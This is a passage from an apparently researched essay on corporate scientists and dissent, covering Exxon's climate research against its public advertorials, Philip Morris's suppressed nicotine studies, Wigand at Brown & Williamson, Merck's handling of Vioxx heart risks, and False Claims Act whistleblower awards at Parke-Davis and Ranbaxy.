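Seven of the 16 projections came from Flannery's modelling in 1985, three of them in a chapter he wrote with Hoffert, so the 16 were not independent successes. In 1982, nobody could know that the forecasts would prove accurate. Cohen's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C was wide, and according to Glaser's primer there was not yet unambiguous evidence that the Earth was warming. But the company's scientists expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and in 1995 the IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Raymond's doubts in 1997 were therefore much harder to reconcile with his researchers' work than the same doubts would have been in 1982.

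### What Exxon's scientists wrote and what the public read

In their 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company. Of these, 36 were "advertorials", paid advertisements in the *New York Times* written in the style of opinion articles. They marked passages that acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and caused by humans, then classified each document's overall position. One of them coded all the documents, and both independently coded a random sample of 36 documents, agreeing on 89% of the overall positions.

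They did not count all doubt against the company. They treated doubt that warming was real as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt that humans were causing it as reasonable up to 1995, because those were the years when the IPCC first reached each conclusion. With that allowance, the results were as follows:

| Type of document | Total | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
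| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. The classification of the internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, 3 of 18 acknowledged human-caused warming without expressing doubt, 11 mixed acknowledgement with doubt, and 4 expressed only doubt. Exxon's staff therefore often wrote about uncertainty, but usually alongside the evidence for warming, which most of the advertorials left out.

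ExxonMobil has pointed to its published papers as proof that it never hid its research. Supran and Oreskes agree that it did not suppress climate science, unlike tobacco companies, whose lawyers suppressed research. They argue that it misled the public. The median Exxon paper had 21 citations, which suggests tens or hundreds of readers, while the company's advertorials reached millions.

Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* describes a rebuttal of the Harvard study that Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president of research and development, published in 2020. He argued that the study had attributed Mobil's advertorials to Exxon, although the two were separate companies until 1999, and had then contrasted them with Exxon's internal documents. He also complained that the study covered only a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, and that the environmental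 group Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" these. He cited a review, commissioned by ExxonMobil, that criticized the study's method.

Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that they had labelled each advertorial with the company that placed it, and that most of the other advertorials had nothing to do with climate. They added that ExxonMobil had paid for the review to defend itself against lawsuits and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. They also cited a 1983 Mobil report on the greenhouse effect to show that Mobil knew the science too. In an addendum the same year, they searched 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether humans were warming the planet, 28 (72%) expressed doubt.

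The larger search mostly answers the complaint about cherry-picking. Swarup's point about the merger is stronger, at least for the researchers, because a 1997 Mobil advertisement did not put Exxon's scientists in conflict with their own employer. But Raymond was Exxon's chairman when he spoke in Beijing, and ExxonMobil placed an advertorial titled "Unsettled Science" in 2000. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist whose data it used, called that use "very misleading".

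Both sides have interests in the dispute. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Accurately Predicted Global Warming, Years Before Casting Doubt on Climate Science* (2023) reports that the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for Supran's work and has also supported Inside Climate News and groups backing lawsuits against Exxon. Oreskes had been a paid consultant to a law firm that sued the company. An ExxonMobil spokesman rejected the 2023 findings and pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared the company of misleading investors about the risks it faced from climate change. The outcome of that case did not depend on whether the company had misled the general public about the science.

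### Why so few of the researchers objected

Several of the researchers left before the public advertising campaign began, so their failure to object to it as employees was not conformity. Black retired in 1983 and died in 1988, according to Inside Climate News' *James F. Black*. Richard Werthamer, who supervised the carbon dioxide programme, also left in 1983, according to Democracy Now!'s *Exxon Knew of Role of Fossil Fuel in Global Warming Decades Ago*. Edward Garvey, who collected data on the tanker, worked at Exxon for five years from 1978. Hoffert's consultancy ended in 1987.

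They could still have spoken as outsiders in the 1990s, and Hoffert, a university professor, did not need Exxon's money. He and Garvey testified to Congress in October 2019, four years after journalists had published the internal documents. Garvey confirmed in his *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee by Dr. Edward A. Garvey* (2019) that concern about climate change had led Exxon to commit to a significant research effort in 1978. Inside Climate News reported in *Former Exxon Scientists Tell Congress of Oil Giant's Climate Research* that Hoffert told the committee how much the company's 1990s advertisements had distressed him. The testimony helped establish what Exxon had known, but it came more than two decades after the campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit emissions.

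For those who stayed, the company's division of labour made confrontation easier to avoid. Hoffert recalled that he, Flannery and Callegari often discussed politics but "always separated the politics from the science". Before Shaw attended a federal air quality commission meeting in 1980, his manager wanted public affairs executives to brief him on the other participants' possible hidden agendas. Shaw nevertheless wrote to the commission afterwards that it was "timely to consider ways of reducing CO2 emissions now". Exxon was not yet campaigning against such policies, so he was not defying the company.

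The separation of research from advertising mattered more once the campaign had begun. Haroon Kheshgi joined Exxon in 1986 and co-authored 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed papers in the 2017 study. He contributed to the IPCC chapter that reported a discernible human influence on the climate, and later to the summary of the IPCC's 2001 report. In the same years, Exxon's advertorials contradicted its scientific papers. A researcher in his position could do accurate work, publish it and leave the advertisements to another department. The arrangement also suited management. Cohen had written in his 1982 memo that the research gave Exxon "the credentials required to speak with authority", and Exxon later cited those credentials when lobbying officials.

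Loyalty may also have played a part. In 1978 Harold Weinberg, a research manager, hoped Exxon would lead a project "aimed at benefitting mankind". The company later paid for the research and published the results. Staff who remembered this had some reason to think managers would listen to them, and Hirschman would expect such people to put off leaving. But this is a guess, since the researchers who have spoken publicly have not explained their silence this way.

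Others said they had changed their minds. Cohen retired in 2003 as a manager of strategic planning. In a 2008 essay, quoted in Inside Climate News' *Roger Cohen*, he wrote that at retirement he was "well convinced" that the IPCC's case was very tight, but that he then examined the details and found it flimsy. He joined the board of a group that defends carbon dioxide and fossil fuels, and campaigned for the American Physical Society to weaken its statement on climate change.

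Once Cohen had retired and was free to speak, he attacked the consensus he had once summarised for the company. This does not fit the idea that Exxon's scientists all privately believed in the danger and kept quiet to protect their salaries. Yet if his account is accurate, he was a manager at Exxon and still accepted the IPCC's case while Raymond was publicly disputing it. Some of his silence before 2003 may therefore have been conformity, even though his later scepticism was sincere.

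Flannery's change is harder to interpret because it came while he was rising through the company. In a 1999 paper based on a speech to Exxon's European affiliates, he wrote that the jury was "still out", especially on any measurable link to human activity. In 2002, as Exxon's science strategy manager, he urged the White House to put more emphasis on uncertainty in federal climate research. He may have changed his mind because of evidence, or because he had spent twenty years among colleagues whose business depended on oil. He declined to explain himself to Inside Climate News.

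Michael MacCracken, a government-funded scientist, had edited and co-written reports with Exxon's researchers but did not work for the company. When the American Petroleum Institute asked him in 1991 for a paper stressing the uncertainties in climate science, he refused. A decade later, when he was the federal government's senior scientist for climate change research, Exxon's chief lobbyist urged the White House to replace him and three colleagues, or at least keep them out of decisions. In September 2002, as he was leaving the post, MacCracken wrote to Exxon's board that its opposition to the main scientific findings was "rather appalling" for such an established scientific organisation.

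## Tobacco company scientists and the control of nicotine research

Exxon's executives disputed climate science in public but let the company's researchers publish it. At Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, managers and lawyers decided whether outsiders would learn of the company's nicotine research. In the early 1980s two psychologists there, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, gathered strong evidence about why people smoke, while the company publicly denied that smoking was addictive.

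### Rats that pressed a lever for nicotine

DeNoble joined Philip Morris in April 1980 to help find a nicotine analogue, a modified molecule that would have nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain but put less strain on the heart. He had been a young drug-dependence researcher at the University of Minnesota. Salon reports that the company doubled his salary and let him spend $2 million in his first year. He took the job because he thought a safer cigarette would do some good.

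*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, sworn evidence for a lawsuit that the US government brought against the tobacco companies in 1999, describes DeNoble's main experiment. His team ran a tube into a rat's vein and put the rat in a chamber with two levers, one that did nothing and one that started a pump that delivered nicotine. If a rat presses the working lever more often and keeps doing so, the drug is a reinforcer, meaning that the animal will work to get it. Earlier experimenters had used food to encourage the rats, which made it hard to tell whether they wanted the nicotine. DeNoble's team used no food and delivered each dose in three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13. The rats still pressed for nicotine, and pressed more often when the dose was smaller.

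The team then used two other drugs to find out where nicotine was acting, and found that the rats were pressing the lever for its effect on the brain. Rats did not dose themselves when given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, but they kept pressing the lever when given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only outside the central nervous system.

This did not prove that nicotine is addictive. DeNoble testified that self-administration is one hallmark of a drug with potential for abuse but is not enough on its own. The rats worked less hard for nicotine than rats do for cocaine, although rats also work less hard for alcohol than for cocaine. Mele found that rats developed tolerance, needing higher doses to show the same effects. But rats that had received nicotine regularly showed no change in behaviour when the researchers stopped giving it to them, which was evidence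 against physical dependence. James Charles, DeNoble's manager, called this last finding "most important for PM and the industry". The study that produced it was the only one that the company encouraged DeNoble to publish.

### The withdrawn paper and the closed laboratory

Few colleagues could have supported DeNoble and Mele, because few knew what they were doing. Staff brought the rats in at night or very early in the morning, and for about two years managers forbade the laboratory to discuss its work at research meetings. DeNoble also helped with the company's defence. At his managers' request, he reviewed public health reports that called nicotine addictive, writing as if he were an outside academic. Whatever he thought of the reports, he conformed by leaving out what he knew from the company's own experiments.

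In late 1982 DeNoble presented the research at the New York headquarters. The only question came from Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, who asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". Early in 1983 lawyers arrived at the laboratory and spent about six months reading and copying its documents. DeNoble's managers told him that the industry faced the threat of lawsuits.

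The company had approved his paper on self-administration, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* had accepted it, with publication due that September. In July Charles and the research director, Thomas Osdene, told him to withdraw it, and he did. The same month an outside lawyer, Patrick Sirridge, wrote to his counterpart at Philip Morris that "performing and publishing" nicotine research seemed "ill advised from a litigation point of view". The Medical University of South Carolina's online exhibition *1980* quotes the letter and states that the company closed the laboratory within days.

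DeNoble testified that the closure was slower and less direct. Philip Morris promoted him on 1 August 1983, days after the lawyer's letter. In September managers discussed moving the work to Switzerland, to a university or to an outside contractor. In November the company's president, Shep Pollack, watched the rats press the lever and asked whether this meant nicotine was addicting. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. In January 1984 managers told him to expand the laboratory. On 5 April Charles praised his work, then ordered him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. DeNoble recalled hearing that the research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. He could take a much lower job, leave with a cash settlement or stay on the payroll while he looked for work. He chose the last option.

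DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date when he joined. Like the exit agreements that OpenAI later gave departing staff, it restricted him after he left. In 1985 he asked for permission to publish and Philip Morris refused. He thought a company could fairly delay a paper to obtain a patent, but that Philip Morris was holding back results only because it disliked them. In 1986 he and Mele sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* without permission and spoke at two conferences. A company lawyer wrote after each talk, and the second letter threatened "action" over any further breach. One paper, on the parts of the brain where nicotine acts, had already gone to press. They withdrew the self-administration paper for a second time, and no journal published it.

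### How Congress obtained their release

DeNoble had sent a draft to Jack Henningfield, a friend who became a senior government expert on addiction, so Philip Morris could not keep the findings entirely to itself. Around February 1994, investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was considering whether to regulate cigarettes as drugs, contacted DeNoble, and he told them about the secrecy agreement. The next month Henry Waxman, the congressman who chaired the House subcommittee on health, released copies of the 1983 paper. The journal's former editor confirmed to Deseret News that the paper's author had withdrawn it after acceptance. Henningfield said the withdrawal had delayed research in the field by at least six years.

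On 14 April Waxman questioned the chief executives of seven tobacco companies under oath. All seven denied that nicotine was addictive, according to Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. The Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994) reported that one of them refused to hand over trade secrets and Waxman's side threatened a subpoena. The executives reluctantly agreed to give the subcommittee their animal research and internal memos. Under questioning, William Campbell, the chief executive of Philip Morris USA, also agreed to release DeNoble and Mele from their confidentiality agreements. Only the company could waive these agreements, but a refusal would have been hard to reconcile with Campbell's testimony that it had suppressed nothing.

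The two men testified on 28 April, ten years after the laboratory closed. The Roanoke Times (1994) reported that they described the secrecy and said company representatives had photographed one of them speaking at a professional conference. Steve Parrish, a Philip Morris executive, replied that any industrial laboratory keeps secrets for competitive reasons.

Campbell had already given the company's main defence, which Frontline also published. He said DeNoble had published two full papers and five abstracts on related work, other researchers had shown by 1981 that nicotine was a reinforcer, and Henningfield had cited the unpublished manuscript in 1984. The manuscript did not conclude that nicotine was addictive, and it reported no physical dependence. The Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* quoted an earlier statement in which Philip Morris said it had sought no injunction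 and had told DeNoble not to publish on one occasion when he had skipped its review process.

Campbell was right that the paper did not prove addiction, and some press reports overstated its findings. But his points do not explain why DeNoble withdrew it. Philip Morris had reviewed and approved the manuscript in January 1983, six months before ordering him to withdraw it, so the complaint about skipping review can apply only to his attempts in 1986. The company did not need an injunction, because it had the contract and DeNoble was afraid of what it might do.

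### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown & Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, became head of research at Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American tobacco company, in January 1989. The company paid him more than $300,000 a year, and like DeNoble he expected to work on a safer cigarette. He gave his account on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, and Senator Lautenberg put the transcript in the Congressional Record in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed* (1996).

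Wigand said that a company lawyer, Kendrick Wells, rewrote the minutes of a meeting of scientists from across the parent group, British American Tobacco, to remove their discussion of a safer cigarette. Calling one cigarette safer would imply that others were dangerous, which smokers could use in court. A lawyer then began accompanying Wigand to meetings. Wigand said that when he complained to the company's president, Thomas Sandefur, Sandefur told him to stop talking about safer cigarettes, and he did. He said that he had a family and a comfortable salary, and that he "took the money" and did his job. None of Exxon's researchers has described conforming so frankly. Wells denied under oath that he had altered the minutes, and Sandefur's lawyers called Wigand's account of the conversations false.

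Wigand dissented over coumarin, a sweet flavouring that causes liver tumours in mice. The company had taken it out of its cigarettes but still used it in a pipe tobacco. He wrote to Sandefur that he could not in conscience continue with it. According to Wigand, Sandefur decided to keep looking for a substitute because removing coumarin at once would hurt sales. Brown & Williamson fired Wigand in March 1993, citing poor performance. His appraisals had been good for three years and bad in the fourth, which is consistent with either retaliation or a real decline in his work. The company later removed coumarin while insisting that it had never endangered smokers, and the broadcast does not show whether Wigand's memo contributed.

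Several months after firing Wigand, Brown & Williamson sued him for discussing his severance package, which it said broke his confidentiality agreement. It stopped his severance pay and his family's health insurance, although one of his daughters needed expensive daily care. To get the insurance back, he signed a stricter, lifelong agreement. In the spring of 1994, after notifying the company, he spoke to investigators from Congress and the FDA. That April an anonymous caller twice threatened his children. Wigand said he did not know who was behind the calls.

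*60 Minutes* interviewed Wigand in August 1995, but CBS's management held the interview back because it feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network, perhaps for billions of dollars, for interfering with his contract. The company sued Wigand that autumn and obtained a Kentucky court order barring him from speaking further. He nevertheless testified in November in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. The *Wall Street Journal* published his testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February.

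Brown & Williamson's investigators had meanwhile questioned Wigand's friends and family, and its lawyers had compiled a 500-page dossier accusing him of wife-beating, shoplifting and claiming $95.20 for dry cleaning under false pretences. The *Journal* checked the main claims and found that many of the serious ones rested on "scanty or contradictory evidence" and some were untrue. A lawyer for the company stood by the dossier and pointed out that CBS was not neutral. The network had paid Wigand $12,000 to analyse leaked Philip Morris documents and had agreed to cover his liability in the company's lawsuit. By then Wigand was going through a divorce and teaching high-school science for $30,000 a year. Brown & Williamson dropped its lawsuit in 1997 as part of the tobacco companies' proposed settlement with the states.

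### Leaked files and lawsuits by the states

People could check the claims of Wigand and his former employer, Brown & Williamson, against the company's own confidential files. Merrill Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had taken thousands of pages of them without permission. They reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, whose team analysed them in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995) found that from 1962 to 1984 staff at the company and its parent consistently regarded nicotine as the reason people used tobacco. In the early years, officials wrote explicitly about addiction.

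The states then used this evidence in lawsuits against the companies. Smokers and their families had been suing since at least the 1960s, and the companies had answered that people chose to smoke. The states had made no such choice, and they sued to recover what public health insurance had spent on smokers' illnesses. They could also take sworn testimony, which is how Wigand's account became public despite his contract and the objections of CBS's lawyers. Ogden (1998), an adviser to the Attorney General, testified to Congress that 42 states had sued since 1994. The 1997 settlement needed legislation that Congress never passed, but the largest companies reached a final agreement with 46 states in November 1998.

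The subpoena threat, the leak and the lawsuits all came from outside the companies' management. DeNoble and Wigand had each tried internal channels first, with little success.

### When the company changed its mind, did its scientists?

In October 1999 Philip Morris announced on its website that smoking is addictive "as that term is most commonly used today". Mars and Ling (2008) read courtroom testimony by eight scientists, four who worked for tobacco companies and four who appeared for people suing the companies. Where possible, they compared one transcript from before the announcement with one from after it.

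The scientists disagreed partly about the definition of addiction. In 1964 an official advisory committee classified smoking as a "habituation" because it used the World Health Organization's definition of addiction, which required intoxication, among other things. The committee's specialist on the subject, Maurice Seevers, had been a paid consultant to American Tobacco and planned to resume that work. In 1988 the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, adopted a newer definition and called nicotine addictive. A company scientist in the 1990s could therefore truthfully deny that nicotine was addictive if he used the older definition, which most of his field had abandoned.

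All four company witnesses rejected the addiction label before October 1999. Their later testimony differed:

| Witness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Donald DeBethizy, R.J. Reynolds | Nicotine is not addictive | Nicotine is addictive by the definition in common use |
| Richard Carchman, Philip Morris | Did not know whether nicotine made quitting hard | Nicotine can be part of what makes quitting hard |
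| Sharon Boyse, British American Tobacco, later Brown & Williamson | Smoking is like eating cake and chocolate | Warmer towards the 1988 definition, but rejected the comparison with heroin |
| John Robinson, R.J. Reynolds | Smoking is a habit | No transcript available |

The four witnesses on the other side did not change their views. Mars and Ling concluded that the company scientists had followed their employers. They found no major scientific discovery in those years that would explain the shift, and Carchman answered "Nothing" when asked what had changed in the science between 1994 and 2000.

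His answer is better evidence than the numbers. Only three company witnesses testified both before and after the announcement, and only DeBethizy clearly reversed himself. The plaintiffs' witnesses are a weak comparison because nobody on their side had changed position, so they had no such lead to follow. Companies also choose which scientists testify for them and are unlikely to choose one who disagrees, so the transcripts cannot show how common conformity was among laboratory staff. They also cannot show whether DeBethizy changed his mind in 2000 or had held the same view all along and could only then say so.

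## Drug company scientists, regulators and whistleblower awards

Philip Morris could keep its nicotine research secret because no agency had a right to see it before the company sold cigarettes. A drug maker, by contrast, must give the FDA its trial results before it can sell a medicine in the United States or change the claims on its label. Government scientists check those results, so experts outside the company can dispute its reading of the evidence even if no employee speaks up. They did so with the painkiller Vioxx, but the drug stayed on sale for years.

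### What Merck's scientists wrote about Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx in May 1999. It relieved pain no better than older drugs such as naproxen, but it was meant to cause less stomach bleeding, a side effect of the older drugs that killed thousands of Americans a year. Aspirin and some older painkillers stop blood platelets from clumping into clots, and Vioxx does not. In 1996, well before any trial had shown a problem, Merck scientists were predicting that patients on Vioxx would have more heart disease than patients on an aspirin-like drug, according to testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a November 2004 hearing.

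This made a large trial awkward to design. Allowing patients to take aspirin might erase Vioxx's stomach advantage, but forbidding it might lead to more heart attacks in the Vioxx group. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman 2021), a strongly critical study, quotes the scientists' e-mails. In February 1997 Briggs Morrison warned that without aspirin "you will get more thrombotic events and kill the drug". Alise Reicin suggested excluding patients with existing heart disease, so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

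The trial, called VIGOR, compared Vioxx at twice its usual dose with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, and excluded anyone who needed aspirin for their heart. Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but patients taking it had about five times as many heart attacks. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist, told the senators that treating 1,000 such patients with Vioxx for a year would prevent 24 stomach and bowel events, about eight of them serious, and add six heart attacks.

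Edward Scolnick, the president of Merck's research laboratories, wrote to colleagues in March 2000 that the heart events were "clearly there" and "mechanism based as we worried it was". He meant that they came from the same biological action that spared the stomach. In public, Merck explained the difference between the groups by saying that naproxen had protected the hearts of the patients who took it. The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference, and aspirin prevents about 30%. If naproxen worked as well as aspirin, Vioxx would still have more than tripled the risk.

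Scolnick told Merck's chief executive in January 2001 that it was "IMPOSSIBLE TO PROVE" that naproxen explained all of the difference. That August, Morrison described the company's analysis as "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data". Both disagreed with the company about facts, and neither took the dispute outside it. Scolnick also had power at Merck, and he could doubt its explanation while sharing its commercial aims. Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005) reported that he worried about the drug's safety but was also upset that the FDA was pressing for a warning on the label.

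Another exchange looks more like pressure to conform. In 2000 a senior Merck scientist concluded that Vioxx had probably killed a 73-year-old woman in a trial. Colleagues urged him to change his view "so that we don't raise concerns", according to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial*. Merck later told the FDA that the cause of death was unknown.

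The public knows about these e-mails because patients sued. According to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*, the internal record runs to 20 million pages. The patients' lawyers had good reason to pick the most damaging e-mails, so the quotations show that some scientists had doubts, but not how many did.

### How Merck presented the trial

VIGOR, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, which was 0.5, but the risk of heart attack on naproxen relative to Vioxx, which was 0.2. Expressed the same way as the stomach figure, the risk of heart attack on Vioxx was five times the risk on naproxen (1 ÷ 0.2). The arithmetic was correct, but a hurried doctor would have seen two reassuringly small numbers.

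The article also left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Including them raised that group's count from 17 to 20, against 4 in the comparison group, and the ratio from 4.25 to 5. In December 2005 the editors published an "expression of concern", saying that at least two of the Merck authors had known about the missing cases. The authors replied that the extra cases did not change their conclusions, which is fair if only the ratio is considered. The editors were not neutral either. Their journal had sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck, and one of them admitted that lax editing might have helped the authors mislead readers.

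### Why the challenge came from outside

The FDA had the full results. In February 2001 its reviewer Shari Targum noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's theory. A committee of outside advisers discussed the data in public that month. One of them, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, spoke cautiously at the meeting, but in August he, Debabrata Mukherjee and Eric Topol published a more worrying analysis in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). They called a trial designed to measure heart risk "mandatory". They didn't need a leak or a whistleblower to make this argument, because the evidence had passed through a regulator.

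Merck could still put pressure on outsiders. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford researcher who consulted for the company, kept asking for more heart data. When he did not get it, he added a slide to his lectures showing a man hiding under a blanket. He testified that Merck warned him of serious consequences and that a senior vice president called his superiors to complain. Stanford, his employer, defended him by protesting to Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, and Singh said the threats stopped at once.

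The FDA was slow to act even though it had the data. It received the VIGOR results in June 2000, but the label did not mention them until April 2002, and then under precautions rather than in the more prominent warnings section. Singh blamed the need to negotiate the wording with the company. David Graham, a drug safety official at the FDA, studied patient records with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente and concluded in 2004 that doctors should stop prescribing the high dose. He testified that his managers pressed him to change that conclusion, and that one of them called the study a "scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether to warn against it, so it was reviewing its own decision.

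Merck eventually acted because of its own trial, APPROVe, which compared Vioxx with a placebo to test whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Patients on Vioxx had twice the risk of a heart attack or stroke. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, within a week of Gilmartin hearing the result.

### Merck's defence

Gilmartin told the senators that the 1996 discussions were about older painkillers protecting the heart, and that nobody yet had even a theory that Vioxx might harm it. Singh, a critic, agreed that the harm was not known then. After VIGOR, Merck checked two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems and found no more heart trouble on Vioxx than on a placebo. It also planned to pool heart data from three large placebo-controlled trials, including APPROVe. Gilmartin said his wife had taken Vioxx until the day Merck withdrew it.

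Merck's board commissioned an investigation by John Martin, a former federal judge. His 1,700-page report cost $21 million and concluded that management had "acted with integrity", according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006). It also criticised poor judgment in some of the company's public statements. A securities lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* found the verdict unsurprising because Merck had paid for the investigation.

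Merck's defense of its conduct is good for 1996 but weaker after the VIGOR trial. The Alzheimer's trials were its best evidence, but in April 2001 Merck's pooled analysis of them showed a significant increase in deaths from all causes among patients on Vioxx. *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that the company did not publish this finding or tell the FDA about it promptly. In 2000 Merck had considered a trial designed to measure heart risk, but staff saw no "compelling marketing need" for one and feared that it would send the wrong signal.

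The number of people harmed by the delay is uncertain. Graham applied the risks in Merck's trials to everyone in the United States who took the drug, and estimated 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths. Gilmartin called such figures speculation and said the extra risk in APPROVe appeared only after 18 months, which would mean that most short-term users were not harmed. Psaty thought the data were too limited to show when the risk began.

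In 2011 Merck agreed to pay $950 million, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*. It pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. It also settled civil claims that it had misled doctors and state health programmes about the drug's heart safety, without admitting wrongdoing.

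### Researchers whose contracts barred them from publishing

Nissen and Singh could publish because no contract with Merck prevented it. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared Synthroid, the leading brand of thyroid hormone, with three cheaper versions in a study paid for by Synthroid's maker. Her contract, however, barred her from publishing without the company's written consent.

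By the end of 1990 Dong had found that all four drugs worked equally well. Boots, which by then owned Synthroid, attacked her methods, although the university's review found only minor flaws. JAMA accepted the paper, but Dong withdrew it in January 1995 because Boots had threatened to sue and the university's lawyers had told her that she would have to defend herself. A newspaper exposed the affair in 1996, the FDA pressed the company, and JAMA published the paper in April 1997. Dong's position resembled that of DeNoble, the Philip Morris psychologist who also withdrew an accepted paper. Boots did not pay her salary, but her university job could not protect her from a lawsuit unless the university was willing to defend her in court.

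Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, faced a similar threat over a possible danger to patients. The drug maker Apotex helped fund her trials of deferiprone, a treatment for excess iron in the blood. In 1996 she concluded that the drug was failing some patients and decided to tell them. Apotex disputed her reading of the data, stopped the trials and threatened legal action, but she told the patients anyway. Regulators in Europe and the United States later approved deferiprone, so she may have been too pessimistic. But in 1996 her patients had to decide whether to keep taking the drug, and they needed to know about her doubts.

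### How a False Claims Act suit works

A regulator can read only the data that a company submits, and cannot easily tell invented figures from real ones. For that it may need an insider. The False Claims Act, a US law against cheating the federal government, pays insiders who come forward. It applies to medicines because public health programmes such as Medicaid buy so many of them. A suit runs as follows:

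1. The whistleblower files a complaint in a federal court under seal, so that neither the company nor the public sees it, and gives the government the evidence.
2. The Justice Department investigates. The law allows it 60 days, but judges often extend this by years.
3. The department decides whether to join. If it does, it takes charge of the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can carry on alone.
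4. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, though many settle for less. The whistleblower normally receives 15 to 25% of the money recovered if the government joined, and 25 to 30% if it did not.

David Franklin, a biologist, worked for four months in 1996 at Parke-Davis, a division of the drug company Warner-Lambert, where his job was to talk to doctors as a scientific expert. The FDA had approved the company's drug Neurontin only as an add-on treatment for epilepsy, but Parke-Davis was promoting it for bipolar disorder, pain, migraine and many other conditions. Companies may not market a drug for unapproved uses, although doctors may prescribe it for them. A study had found that a placebo worked at least as well as Neurontin for bipolar disorder. Franklin described himself as "the individual paid to lie to doctors", according to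 California Healthline's *Pfizer Agrees To Settle Neurontin Whistleblower Lawsuit for $430 Million*. The promotion was in the company's own marketing plans, so an internal report would have told management nothing new. Franklin collected documents, left the company and sued.

In August 2004 Rajinder Kumar, Dinesh Thakur's boss at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, asked him to find out how reliable the company's data were. A colleague warned Thakur that he would lose his job if he kept digging, according to an extract from Katherine Eban's book in ThePrint. Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013) recounts that he found staff had substituted cheaper ingredients, manipulated tests and passed off brand-name drugs as Ranbaxy's own to win FDA approval. Late in 2004 Kumar showed a board committee 24 slides, which reported fabricated data for more than 200 products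 in over 40 countries. Thakur later said that the company failed to correct the problems, which left him "with no choice but to alert healthcare authorities".

| | Franklin (Parke-Davis) | Thakur (Ranbaxy) |
|---|---|---|
| Suit filed | 1996 | 2007 |
| Settlement | May 2004 | May 2013 |
| Criminal fines and forfeiture | $240 million | $150 million |
| Civil payments | $190 million | $350 million |
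| Whistleblower's award | $24.64 million | $48.6 million |

The Neurontin amounts come from the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004). *Generic Drug Manufacturer to Pay $500 Million* puts the federal share of Ranbaxy's civil payment at $231.8 million, so Thakur received 21% of that share. Both companies pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

### Do awards encourage bad claims?

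If an employee decides purely by weighing *p* × *B* against *C*, an award adds *q* × *A* to the benefits of speaking up, where *q* is the chance that the government recovers money and *A* is her share. She may then report even if she has little hope of changing anything. Critics object that she may also report on thin evidence, since even a small chance of $20 million is valuable. The law limits this by paying awards only when the government recovers money, and lawyers who work for a share of the award have little reason to take hopeless cases. A company must still pay to defend itself against any weak suit that goes ahead.

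Awards may also tempt employees to keep quiet at work while the fraud grows and their share grows with it, though waiting is risky because a colleague who files first can block a later suit over the same fraud. Thakur's findings reached Ranbaxy's directors more than two years before he sued, and most of the company insiders whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed for a 2010 study of drug industry whistleblowers said they had first tried to fix the problem internally. That is reassuring, although people who have won awards have an obvious reason to remember events that way.

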